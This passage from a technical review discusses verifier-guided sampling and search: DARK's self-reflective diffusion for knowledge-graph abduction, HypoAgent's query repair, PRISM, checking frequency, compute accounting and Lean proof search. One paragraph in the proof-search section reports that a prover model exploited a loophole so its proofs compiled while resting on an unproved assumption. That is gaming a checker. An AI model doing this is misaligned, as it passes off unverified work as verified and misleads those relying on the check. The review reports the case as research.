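At each step, VGB stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. If the checker overrates a text by 10%, the weights for moving into that text and for moving back out of it both rise by 10%, so the two effects cancel. In the long run, how often VGB visits a finished text depends only on the model's probability for that text and its final reward, so errors along the way affect the speed of the search but not its result.

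Deleting tokens also helps when a checker detects mistakes late. If its estimate reflects every token except the newest, it can't help choose the next token. One step later, it can show that the previous token was bad, and VGB can go back.

The main theorem assumes that rewards for finished texts are exact and that the checker's relative error is bounded on every unfinished text. Under these conditions, the error in the final distribution doesn't grow with length. The walk takes roughly *H*² steps and may end on an unfinished text, so it may need about *H* repetitions, for a total of roughly *H*³ steps. For 12 tokens, that is 1,728 steps before constant factors, though a known modification reduces the total to about *H*². A second theorem assumes only that the checker's errors are small on average, and doesn't require exact final rewards. Its guarantee is weaker: for most good answers, the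 probability of producing them isn't far below what it should be.

In experiments, VGB generated more coherent sentences without the letter "e" than a forward-only sampler did. When generating tests for a Python function, it also came closer to the correct distribution of test lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. These gains mostly required extra computation.

DARK doesn't meet the conditions of the main theorem. It fills positions in any order, although *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* extends the approach to that setting. More importantly, DARK scores complete queries with the same fallible network. An exact search would make these final scores exact, at least for the recorded facts. The checker's relative error would still have to be limited, and it isn't if the checker gives a score of zero to even one unfinished query that could succeed.

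### Repairing a query from its own results

HypoAgent uses much more information for its repairs, because it finds out which part of a query fails and what else the graph offers. Gao and colleagues pair a small left-to-right generator with a large language model. The generator accepts the same kinds of conditions as CtrlHGen, such as a particular entity or relation. The language model can therefore request a change without writing the new query itself. Each round works like this:

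1. The generator writes a query, and the system runs it on the training graph. A Jaccard score of 0.95 or more ends the search.
2. If the score is lower, the system runs parts of the query separately and counts how many answers each part returns and how many of those are in the observation.
3. It also searches the graph around the observed entities for relations and entities that many of them share.
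4. From these results, the language model proposes new conditions for the generator and also rewrites the query directly. The generator tries both the old and the new conditions.
5. The system ranks all the complete queries, first by whether they meet the user's conditions and then by Jaccard score. It keeps the best query found in any round.

For "speaks Welsh and works at the hospital", the second line would reveal little, because each part covers all three observed people. The third line would help more, because "lives in Cardiff" scores 3/4 by itself, while "works at the hospital" scores 3/5. The language model could then request a query that includes Cardiff, and the generator could generate the right one.

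A real case shows why it helps to leave the composition to the generator. The observation was a set of 13 drugs, and the first query, for drugs that interact with both DB00163 and DB11972, scored 0.231. The graph search suggested a third drug, DB11914, although "interacts with DB11914" scored only 0.097 alone. The language model combined DB11914 with DB11972, and the resulting query scored 0.083. The generator, required only to include DB11914, paired it with DB01590, and that query scored 1.

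The table compares HypoAgent with CtrlHGen and with reduced versions of itself. Best-of-three matches HypoAgent's rounds, not its total candidates.

| Average Jaccard score | BioKG | PharmKG8k | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlHGen, one query | 0.718 | 0.633 | 0.781 |
| CtrlHGen, best of three | 0.758 | 0.704 | 0.810 |
| HypoAgent | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.945 |
| Without testing parts of the query | 0.876 | 0.813 | 0.915 |
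| Without searching around the entities | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.897 |
| Without the diagnosis and repair loop | 0.739 | 0.644 | 0.826 |
| Without queries from new conditions | 0.737 | 0.694 | 0.817 |
| Without directly rewritten queries | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.854 |

Either kind of diagnosis alone achieves most of the gain, while removing the whole loop brings the scores close to those of a single query. New conditions contribute more than direct rewriting. For the last two rows, Gao and colleagues deleted candidates from the records of complete runs and chose again from the rest, so the remaining candidates may still have benefited from the deleted ones.

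HypoAgent seems to help mainly by correcting bad first attempts. On DBpedia50, the standard deviation of scores across cases was 0.31 for a single CtrlHGen query, 0.30 for best-of-three and 0.16 for HypoAgent. The choice of language model mattered less than the loop. HypoAgent scored 0.945 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 0.897 and 0.915 with the other two models tested.

The stopping rule suits these tests poorly because even the reference query misses at least one observed entity on the training graph. With 19 or fewer observed entities, that query can score at most 18/19 (0.947), which is too low to stop, so HypoAgent would try to repair a correct explanation. Keeping the highest-scoring query limits the harm, unless a wrong query matches the incomplete records better.

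On DBpedia50, HypoAgent averaged 4.27 calls to the language model and 1.76 to the generator, and cost 0.014 yuan (roughly 0.2 US cents) per case. A general-purpose agent with the same graph tools and the CtrlHGen generator made 9.33 language model calls, cost about ten times as much and scored 0.839. Each method ran on its own budget, so the amounts of computation were not equal.

### Exact checking or repair?

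The only comparison with DARK used DBpedia50 without user conditions. HypoAgent scored between 0.865 and 0.875, depending on the language model, while DARK scored 0.690 and AbductiveKGR 0.628. In this setting, HypoAgent derives its hints from its own first query. For five football players, that query named a list of Iranian transfers from summer 2012 and scored 0.208. Hints about the query's structure produced the same query. A hint containing the query's relation and entity led the generator to a query naming the list for winter 2011–12, which scored 0.833.

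HypoAgent's lead over DARK is large, but it doesn't show that exact checking beats a learned check, because HypoAgent also has a different generator, a large language model, access to the graph while it works, and a rule that keeps its best query. The baseline is uncertain too, because the DARK paper reports scores on DBpedia50 of 0.725 for DARK and 0.643 for AbductiveKGR.

The comparison with best-of-three is better evidence for repair, since best-of-three presumably also chooses its winner by running queries on the training graph. But the language model and the graph search also contribute to the advantage over best-of-three. The version without the loop doesn't separate checking from repair either, because the diagnosis consists of exact queries and removing repair also removes most of the exact checking.

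A cleaner test would keep HypoAgent's repair loop but replace the exact results with answers predicted by a network. If the scores stayed high, repair would be the main reason for them. The reverse experiment would give DARK an exact check but still prevent it from changing filled tokens, which would show how much exact checking achieves by itself.

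## When to check, and what checking costs

Checking uses computation that could instead pay for more attempts. The usual unit is the model call, one forward pass through the network, and plain sampling takes one call per denoising step. Suppose DARK runs for *T* steps with *p* candidates and reflects every *k* steps. It then has *m* = *T*/*k* reflection steps and *T* − *m* ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues divide a reflection step into generating, checking and selecting, and charge one call per candidate for each part. A reflection step therefore costs 3*p* calls, and the whole run costs

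$$3pm + T - m$$

The factor of 3 looks too high. Selecting a winner only means comparing Jaccard scores, which takes no model call. One call is also enough to generate all the candidates, because the sampler can draw them from the same table of probabilities. Only the checks need a call each, so a reflection step could cost 1 + *p* calls and the whole run *T* + *pm*. Gao and colleagues use big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so the 3 may just be loose bookkeeping. For 64 steps and four candidates, the two counts are:

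| Interval *k* | Reflection steps | Calls, 3*pm* + *T* − *m* | Calls, *T* + *pm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 768 | 320 |
| 2 | 32 | 416 | 192 |
| 4 | 16 | 240 | 128 |
| 8 | 8 | 152 | 96 |
| 16 | 4 | 108 | 80 |
| No checking | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The number of network calls could be reduced further. At most steps the sampler fills no blanks, so the row stays the same and the network's next prediction would be the same too. A 12-token query changes at only about 11 of the 64 steps. If the sampler chose which blanks to fill before calling the network and skipped the steps that fill none, reflecting at every remaining step would take about 55 calls, fewer than the plain sampler uses now. With the same shortcut, the plain sampler would need only about 11.

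A fair comparison between DARK and best-of-N gives both methods the same number of calls. Generating one independent query and checking it at the end takes 65 calls. DARK at *k* = 1 uses either 768 or 320 calls, depending on how the code generates its candidates, so the fair comparison is with best-of-11 or best-of-4, respectively.

### The interval study

Gao and colleagues tested the five intervals in the table on all three graphs. Shorter intervals generally gave better hypotheses. Intervals of 1 and 2 gave nearly equal results, 4 was slightly worse, and longer intervals were worse still. By the higher count, raising *k* from 1 to 2 cuts the number of calls by 46% with almost no loss in quality, and raising it from 1 to 4 cuts the number by 69% with a small loss.

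This is a little surprising, since at *k* = 4 only a quarter of the tokens come from a checked winner. Gao and colleagues conclude that less frequent reflection doesn't make the model drift from the correct line of reasoning. A few well-chosen tokens may be enough to steer the rest. Or selection may add little at any interval, and the study can't rule this out because it has no run without reflection. The decline at long intervals, however, suggests that checking helps somewhat.

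The result for *k* = 16 is uncertain for a different reason. Gao and colleagues count 2 reflections at that interval, but 64/16 is 4. Their counts for the other intervals are correct, so this is probably a slip. If the sampler reflected only twice, the result belongs to an interval of about 32.

Even spacing also puts some checks at poor moments. At *k* = 16, the algorithm reflects with 64, 48, 32 and 16 steps left. The first check evaluates drafts made from a completely blank row, which are the least coherent. The study varied the number of checks but not their placement.

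### Checking only in the early and middle steps

PRISM, the method that asks a diffusion language model whether its own draft is correct, concentrates its checks in one part of the process. With the settings behind the main results of Bai and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Start 16 blank rows and advance them without any checks for the first 10% of the steps.
2. From 10% to 60% of the way through, stop every few steps to complete each row provisionally and score it by the yes-or-no question. Keep the best four rows.
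3. Make copies of those four. In each copy, turn a different random selection of low-confidence tokens back into blanks.
4. Make fewer copies than there were rows before, until the pool has shrunk from 16 rows to 8.
5. Finish the 8 rows without further checks, and take a majority vote on the answer.

The partial remasking in line 3 makes the copies differ and lets the model replace doubtful tokens. In line 5, PRISM saves calls by filling every blank whose top token has a probability above 0.95 and by ending a row once it contains a marked final answer.

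On GSM8K, the school math problems, LLaDA-8B solved 67.6% with a single answer and 256 calls. PRISM raised this to 85.3% with 1,048 calls, and best-of-16 reached 87.5% with 4,096. Bai and colleagues count the yes-or-no checks separately, but the settings they list used only about 25 to 33 per problem, enough to score the shrinking pool roughly three times. DARK at *k* = 1 checks 256 drafts.

Bai and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each one contributed:

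| Version | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 85.30% |
| Without remasking | 84.09% |
| Random pruning instead of checks | 81.59% |
| Random pruning, without remasking | 82.12% |
| Single answer | 67.58% |

Random pruning achieves 14.0 of the 17.7 points that PRISM gains over a single answer, so most of the improvement comes from finishing eight rows and voting. The model's judgments add the other 3.7 points, or about 49 of the 1,319 problems, which justifies about 30 extra calls.

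### How much of the saving comes from finishing early

Much of PRISM's fourfold reduction in calls relative to best-of-16 comes from early stopping. A version that narrowed the pool to a single row used 184 calls, fewer than one plain run, even though it began with 16 rows. A more informative comparison is with a version that never narrowed the pool. It finished 16 rows, as best-of-16 does, but used 2,120 calls, or about 132 per row. The figure for best-of-16 is exactly 16 × 256, so it includes no reduction for runs that finish early.

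Best-of-8 would be a fairer comparison if its rows could stop early too. The table's estimate of the compute for that version uses the calls per row in the 16-row version of PRISM, and assumes that early stopping would not change its accuracy. The last column gives PRISM's range over 16 other settings, each of which changed only the checking window, the interval, the speed of narrowing or the number of survivors.

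| Benchmark | Best-of-8 | Estimated calls | PRISM, main setting | Calls | PRISM, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 1,060 | 85.3% | 1,048 | 82.8–85.3% |
| MATH-500 | 36.8% | 1,316 | 42.8% | 1,304 | 38.0–41.8% |
| HumanEval | 81.7% | 2,608 | 79.3% | 2,480 | 68.3–78.7% |
| MBPP | 33.2% | 2,744 | 38.2% | 2,576 | 27.6–32.8% |

PRISM beats best-of-8 at every setting on the two math benchmarks, though sometimes barely, but on the two programming benchmarks it loses at every setting except the main one on MBPP. The main setting scored best or tied for best in all these comparisons, which Bai and colleagues ran on the same test problems as the headline results. The headline figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

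The evidence about timing has the same weakness. A window from 10% to 60% scored highest on all four benchmarks, and a window from 40% to 90% scored 2.0 to 6.7 points lower. That fits the idea that checks work best after the drafts become coherent and before the answer settles. But on MBPP, a window from 5% to 55% scored 8.6 points below the best one, although the two overlap almost completely. On the same benchmark, checking every 2, 3 or 4 steps scored 28.6%, 38.2% and 32.8% respectively. Such large differences between similar settings look more like luck than a real optimum, and one lucky run at the main setting would make it score highest in every comparison that includes it.

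### Are later checks more reliable?

Drafts become more complete over time, so one might expect later checks to be more accurate. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking a much larger language model, with 235 billion parameters, which rows it would keep. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which here is simply the share of PRISM's chosen rows that the larger model also chose. They also report expected calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a score expresses and how often the reference judge agrees. These are the results for a final pool of eight rows:

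| | Agreement, first check | Agreement, last check | Calibration error, first | Calibration error, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.231 | 0.091 |
| MATH-500 | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.204 | 0.097 |

Calibration improved a lot, but agreement about which rows to keep got worse. A checker can be well calibrated and still be bad at choosing rows. If it gives every row a score of 0.8 and 80% of the rows are good, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

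The drop in agreement is larger than it looks because chance agreement rises over the window. The first check keeps 4 of 16 rows, so a random choice would agree with the larger model at a rate of 0.25. Late in the window, PRISM keeps 4 of 8, which raises chance agreement to 0.50, so the observed 0.64 is only a modest improvement. This is probably because the late rows were copied from the same few survivors and differ less from one another. If so, late checks are less useful even if the checker hasn't become any worse. Agreement is also measured only against another model's choices, and Bai and colleagues do not report how often the surviving rows led to correct answers.

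### How often to verify

Researchers have studied checking frequency more closely in models that write from left to right. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a search with an adjustable interval, *g*, between checks. The search keeps several partial solutions and writes a few alternative next steps for each, where a step is roughly a paragraph. A checker scores the alternatives, and the search extends the best ones by *g* − 1 steps before it branches again. With *g* = 1 this is ordinary beam search, and with *g* equal to the length of a solution it is best-of-N.

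If a solution has *L* steps and the search writes *B* alternatives at each branching point, each place in the search costs

$$\frac{L}{g}\,(g-1+B)\ \text{steps written} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{L}{g}\,B\ \text{checks}$$

For 12 steps and four alternatives, the cost falls quickly at first:

| Check every | Steps written | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| step | 48 | 48 |
| 2 steps | 30 | 24 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 16 |
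| 4 steps | 21 | 12 |

Checking less often frees computation that the search can use to keep more partial solutions. With a strong 7-billion-parameter math model as the generator and a small checker, checking every third step solved about 88% of MATH-500. Checking every step needed roughly four times the computation to reach 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model did best on the same problems with a check at every step, presumably because it was more likely to make a mistake between checks. Less frequent checking also worked better with larger computation budgets, though harder problems within the MATH collection benefited from more frequent checks.

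The pattern did not hold on AIME, a set of still harder competition problems. There, sparser checks often did better at medium and large budgets, even with the weak generator. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on these problems, or that the checker's scores may be less reliable on them.

They also chose *g* for each difficulty level and budget using 250 separate problems, which avoids the tuning problem in PRISM's results. With 64 solutions per question, the tuned search solved 90.1% of MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N, and used about half the computation. However, *g* controls how often the search branches as well as how often it checks, and most of the savings came from writing fewer alternatives. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of checking less often.

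Frequent checks can be redundant because a solution's score often changes little between them. Chen and colleagues found that more than half the time, the score changed by less than 1% of the score range over two steps.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, argue by contrast that larger budgets favor finer checking. But their theory assumes that finer checks are more accurate, and in their results, checking the finished answer still did better on easy problems at the larger budget.

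Checking at a fixed interval may not be the best approach. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a method that checks selectively. It solved 55.2% of MATH problems with 44.8 checks per problem, while beam search solved 51.8% with 64 checks and best-of-64 solved 42.4%. DARK could similarly skip the check when its drafts are identical, which often happens near the end.

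### Counting the whole cost

A count of checks leaves out the generator's work, and a count of denoising steps leaves out the checks. Gwak and colleagues put the parts together in a formula for the delay from request to finished answer:

$$\text{delay} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(G_t\,C_{\text{fwd}} + C_{\text{policy}}\right) + C_{\text{sys}}$$

$G_t$ is the number of model calls at step *t*, and $C_{\text{fwd}}$ is the time per call, which depends on the length of the row and the number of rows the hardware processes together. $C_{\text{policy}}$ is the time spent deciding which blanks to fill, and $C_{\text{sys}}$ covers overhead such as moving data in memory.

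Gwak and colleagues warn against comparing methods by *T* alone. DARK takes 64 steps both without checking and at *k* = 1, but $G_t$ rises from 1 to 5, or to 12 by Gao and colleagues' count. Bilal and colleagues' S3, with four rows and two continuations of each, makes about eight evaluations per step. *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) splits a budget of *B* calls into the *T* calls that plain sampling needs and *B* − *T* for search. By this split, DARK at *k* = 1 uses 256 of 320 calls for search by the lower count, or 704 of 768 by the higher one.

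Gwak and colleagues recommend reporting the number of steps, the calls per step and any rule for stopping early. They also recommend showing quality at several budgets, because a result at one well-tuned budget can make a method look better than it is. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the compute required and test several intervals between checks, but they do not report running times.

Model calls also differ in how much time and computation they take. In image generation, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports a checker that takes almost as long as the generator, which needs 800 milliseconds per image. *HSRM* (2026) describes a checker that reads the numbers the generator has already computed while writing, and so needs about 100,000 times less computation per candidate than a 7-billion-parameter checker that rereads the text. If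 DARK used exact search, its count would fall to 64 model calls at every interval, but the searches would still take time. HypoAgent's calls to a large language model take far more computation than calls to DARK's ten-layer network, so comparing only the number of calls would make HypoAgent look more efficient than it is.

Memory can be the tighter limit. Bai and colleagues replaced PRISM's self-check with a separate 8-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.3% to 87.4%. But this increased the parameters held in memory from 8 billion to 16 billion, and Bai and colleagues note that such pairs of models often exceed the capacity of a 40-gigabyte graphics card. Methods that keep many rows also need memory for each row and for any intermediate results they store to save time. For DARK, this memory grows with the number of candidates times the length of a row, but it stays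 small because DARK's observations have at most 32 entities and its queries are short.

Delay also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. On TruthfulQA, PRISM took 1,048 seconds on one graphics card, 11% longer than plain LLaDA, while ReMDM, the random remasking method, took 1,355 seconds. PRISM probably added so little time because it can process its rows together and stop early.

DARK can do less of this because each step depends on the previous check. It can check four drafts together, but it needs one round to predict the blanks and another to check the drafts. Reflection at every step therefore takes 128 rounds in sequence, and reflection at every fourth step takes 80. Eleven independent runs with a final check need only 65 rounds if the hardware can process them side by side. At *k* = 1, best-of-11 would then take about half as long as DARK, even if both methods used the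 same number of calls.

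## How well the method works in experiments

The main test of DARK compares it with AbductiveKGR, the earlier system that writes one query from left to right and stops. Gao and colleagues tested both on FB15k-237, WN18RR and DBpedia50, with the usual 8:1:1 split of facts, 13 query patterns and at most 32 observed entities. They scored each finished query by exact search of the test graph. The published Jaccard scores are averages over five runs, shown here on a scale of 100. The last two rows of the table are plain averages of the 13 published pattern scores.

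| | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARK, published average | 67.2 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| AbductiveKGR, published average | 66.0 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| DARK, recomputed | 67.4 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| AbductiveKGR, recomputed | 66.0 | 72.6 | 64.3 |

On WN18RR, the recomputed average puts DARK slightly behind AbductiveKGR, while the published average puts it a point ahead. The mismatch is probably due to an error rather than a weighted average, since AbductiveKGR's published averages match the unweighted ones on all three graphs. The error could be in DARK's average or in its pattern scores. A single pattern score printed about 15 points too low would explain the whole mismatch.

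DARK has a clear lead on DBpedia50, a small one on FB15k-237 and possibly none on WN18RR. Gao and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so the small lead could be due to chance.

### Where DARK wins and loses

The next table shows DARK's score minus AbductiveKGR's for each pattern. A "chain" follows one relation and then another, as in "countries that border some member of the EU".

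| Pattern | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition (1p) | +1.1 | −9.8 | +6.0 |
| A chain (2p) | +4.8 | +3.8 | +11.6 |
| Two conditions (2i) | −0.1 | −4.3 | +21.6 |
| Three conditions (3i) | −8.1 | −3.6 | +10.4 |
| Two conditions, then a further relation (ip) | +8.2 | −14.0 | +1.7 |
| A chain and a condition (pi) | −3.1 | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| One condition or another (2u) | +5.0 | +7.0 | +14.0 |
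| One condition or another, then a further relation (up) | +2.1 | +5.2 | +4.3 |
| Two conditions, one negated (2in) | +2.8 | +4.1 | +9.1 |
| Three conditions, one negated (3in) | +3.5 | +0.1 | +4.8 |
| A condition and a negated chain (pni) | +0.2 | −5.1 | +8.7 |
| A chain and a negated condition (pin) | +0.6 | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Two conditions, one negated, then a further relation (inp) | +0.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 |

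DARK won 30 of the 39 comparisons, lost eight and tied one. Its worst loss was on "ip" queries in WN18RR, where it scored 68.7 and AbductiveKGR scored 82.7. An "ip" query might ask for the rivers that flow through any Nordic Council member state that has a land border with Finland. On FB15k-237, DARK beat AbductiveKGR on the same pattern by 8.2 points, so the pattern alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

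Gao and colleagues write that DARK's advantage is especially large for queries with "or" or "not". The scores support this for "or", where DARK leads on every graph, but less so for "not". On DBpedia50, DARK's average lead on the five patterns with "not" is 4.9 points, well below its overall lead of 8.2. Its largest gain on that graph is on the pattern with two plain conditions, partly because AbductiveKGR scored only 47.0 on it, compared with 65.6 and 69.4 for the same pattern on the other two graphs.

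The comparison also included three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Each received the facts within two steps of the observed entities as a long list of triples, and averaged between 2.9 and 6.9. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to long prompts, the models' weakness with structured data, and conflicts between the graph and the models' prior knowledge. These results are now mainly of historical interest because, in the later HypoAgent experiments, a general-purpose agent with graph tools and a trained query generator averaged 83.9 on DBpedia50.

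### Three possible reasons for the lead

Unlike AbductiveKGR, DARK fills in blanks in any order, trains on deduction and logic exploration as well as abduction, and chooses among drafts while it generates. The main comparison tests all these differences together, so it can't show which of them matters.

The other experiments only partly fill this gap. The reinforcement-learning comparison shows that training contributes, and the interval study suggests that checking helps somewhat. But Gao and colleagues did not run DARK without reflection, and they used four candidates at every interval. They also did not test best-of-N with the same checker and equal compute, or use an exact checker inside the generation loop.

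Selection alone can produce gains of this size. In the HypoAgent experiments, taking the best of three queries from the CtrlHGen generator instead of one raised the average score by 2.9 to 7.1 points. Those numbers don't transfer directly because the setup was different. Still, DARK leads by only 1.3 points on FB15k-237 by the recomputed averages, and it can check up to 256 drafts while AbductiveKGR makes one attempt. If AbductiveKGR could generate three queries and keep the best, it might well catch up on that graph. On DBpedia50, selection is less likely to explain the whole lead.

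A better experiment would change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| DARK's network and a left-to-right network, one unchecked query each | Training data, rewards and network size | Diffusion |
| DARK's network with and without deduction and logic exploration in training | Sampler | The extra training |
| One unchecked query and the best of several | Network | Having a choice at all |
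| The best of several finished queries and selection during generation | Network, checker and number of model calls | Selecting during generation |
| Predicted answers and exact search of the training graph | Network, interval and number of candidates | The checker's mistakes |

The direct test of self-reflective denoising is to compare selecting candidate explanations during generation with selecting them only at the end, as best-of-N does. If both scored the same, checking at each step would have no advantage over best-of-N.

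The experiment should also vary the number of candidates, perhaps from 1 to 16. The run with one candidate would double as the missing run without reflection.

Detecting small differences between methods would require many observations. In the HypoAgent experiments, the standard deviation of single-query scores on DBpedia50 was 0.31. With that spread, a one-point difference between two separate groups equals two standard errors only when each group has about 7,700 observations, while an eight-point difference needs about 120 per group. Testing both methods on the same observations would probably reduce the number needed, because some observations are hard for every method.

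### Step-by-step checking in language models

Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models that write from left to right. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, could find mistakes in its own reasoning. For each of six tasks, human annotators sorted solutions into 50 sound ones and 50 with an error.

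When Ling and colleagues had the model judge a whole solution at once, it accepted 97% of the sound solutions and caught only 7% of the flawed ones. They then had it write solutions as numbered statements, with each step citing the statements it relied on, and check each step using only the cited statements. With this method, the model accepted 85% of the sound solutions and caught 54% of the flawed ones, which raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 69%. Much of the benefit came from removing distractions, since accuracy was only 57% when the model was given all the earlier statements with each step.

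The better checks did not produce better answers. Ling and colleagues generated ten solutions per problem, discarded any that contained a rejected step, and took a vote among the rest. This was slightly less accurate than a vote among all ten. One reason is that a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. In a problem about dice, for example, the model should have subtracted 1/4 from 1/2, but it subtracted 1/12 from 1/3, which also gives 1/4. Step-by-step checking discards this solution, so the vote loses a correct answer.

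DARK's check would keep such a solution because it covers only the conclusion. That is reasonable for someone who wants the answer to a dice problem. In abduction, however, the user wants the hypothesis itself, so a wrong hypothesis is a failure even if it leads to the right conclusion.

### Selecting during generation or at the end

Stepwise selection should help most with long answers, because it can build on a good beginning. Best-of-N needs a single attempt with every step right, which can take exponentially more samples as answers get longer.

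*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of beam search can avoid this exponential growth in the number of samples. The search ranks unfinished answers by the model's own estimated probabilities and calls an external checker only at the end. The proof assumes that the right answer's beginning is always more probable than any other beginning of the same length. This assumption is strong, because it implies that a model that always wrote its most probable token would already produce the right answer. The paper also constructs a case where the assumption fails and a search that keeps one candidate loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

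Experiments with a trained checker have given mixed results. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8, which generates eight solutions and picks the one whose last step the reward model scores highest, averaged 72.7%. Beam search reached at most 71.9%. Monte Carlo tree search, which finishes partial solutions and uses the final scores to decide where to search next, reached 71.2%. A simpler search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution reached 46.0%. None of the searches significantly beat best-of-8, although they generated much more text.

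At least one of the model's eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the model was capable of more. The reward model's early scores caused a large part of the difficulty. Their correlation with whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best among the search methods. DARK also scores complete drafts, which may reduce this problem, but its early drafts are much cruder than solutions a model has written in order.

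In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), searches guided by a checker did better than repeated independent sampling when the number of samples was small, but fell behind as it grew. This happened especially on difficult problems and on problems unlike the checker's training data.

The most favorable evidence comes from Fadeeva and colleagues, whose method accepts or rejects each step at random, with better odds for steps that score well. They estimated the computation for each method in trillions of arithmetic operations per problem, including the checker's share:

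| Method | Average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of 25 solutions | 56.2% | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the checker | 59.4% | 253 |
| Weighted vote of 25 deliberately varied solutions | 60.6% | 249 |
| Beam search on expected success, then a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Random acceptance of steps, α = 5 | 61.9% | 265 |
| Random acceptance of steps, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

At α = 5, stepwise selection used about 5% more computation than the ordinary weighted vote and was 2.5 points more accurate. It was 1.3 points more accurate than the vote among deliberately varied solutions. The gains over the ordinary weighted vote were larger in science, common sense and logic (3.1 to 4.3 points) than on the two mathematics benchmarks (0.7 and 0.8 points).

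The checker accounts for more than four-fifths of the computation in the weighted vote, because it is much larger than the generator. With the same computation, a plain vote could have used about 140 solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test a plain vote of that size, so the table doesn't show whether this much checking is a better use of computation than generating more solutions.

The methods were also tested with larger budgets, on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Beam search continued to perform well on the mathematics problems closest to the checker's training data. On the science questions, beam search that ranked solutions by the correctness of their steps began to get worse once it kept three solutions and tried three continuations of each. Random acceptance was steadier, probably because it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring candidate. DARK always does, like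 beam search, but it then copies only a few tokens from that candidate.

### Proof search with an exact checker

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can serve as the checker, so researchers can study search with few of the mistakes a trained checker would make. *Reap* (2026) divides recent Lean provers into those that write a whole proof at once and those that propose one step at a time from the current state of the proof.

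*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) compared search with independent sampling from the same model. The system proposes intermediate goals in ordinary language, writes complete Lean proofs guided by those goals, and counts how many Lean accepts. A language model also rates each goal. The search uses the count and the rating to decide which plan to develop further, but never shows Lean's error messages to the model. DARK also uses a score to choose and ignores the details.

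On PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from a university mathematics competition, the search solved more problems than independent sampling with the same number of proof attempts:

| Proof attempts per problem | Independent sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 | 26 |
| 128 | 22 | 36 |

The search solved more problems with 32 attempts than sampling did with 128. On miniF2F, an easier benchmark of competition problems, the search solved 84.2% with 32 attempts and sampling solved 82.4%, a lead of only 1.8 points. For the same number of proof attempts, the search uses more computation because it also writes and rates the goals. With 32 attempts per problem, it can generate 16 goals and 80 ratings.

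Even in Lean, the check wasn't always exact. One of the models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited a loophole to write proofs that compiled and contained no visible placeholder but depended on an unproved assumption. To find these proofs, Bodla and Yang listed the axioms behind every accepted proof. At 32 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, they removed four proofs from the sampling results and 11 from the search results. At 128 attempts, they removed eight and 19. A search that rewards any proof that passes the check could plausibly produce more of these, but Bodla and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search.

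### Keeping the part of a proof that works

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses much more of what Lean reports. The system first writes five complete proofs. If all five fail, it keeps the steps that Lean accepted before the first error and tries to finish the proof from there. The model receives the rejected attempts, the line where each failed and Lean's message about it. Automated tactics also try to repair the failing step.

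One problem is to prove that *n* is at least 64 if it is greater than 10 and is both a square and a cube. The proof assumes that *n* is less than 64 and writes *n* as *x*² and as *t*³. All five first attempts failed at the claim that *t* is less than 4. Lean had accepted the earlier steps, including the claim that *x* is less than 8, so the system kept them. In the next round, the model proved the bound on *t* with a different argument and completed the proof.

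The table shows how many of the 244 test problems in miniF2F each version solved with two inexpensive language models:

| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One proof | 136 | 118 |
| Best of five | 175 | 149 |
| Best of five, then one round of search | 204 | 189 |
| Full system, up to ten rounds | 212 | 202 |
| Full system without Lean's messages | 208 | 197 |
| Full system without the tree of partial proofs | 210 | 204 |

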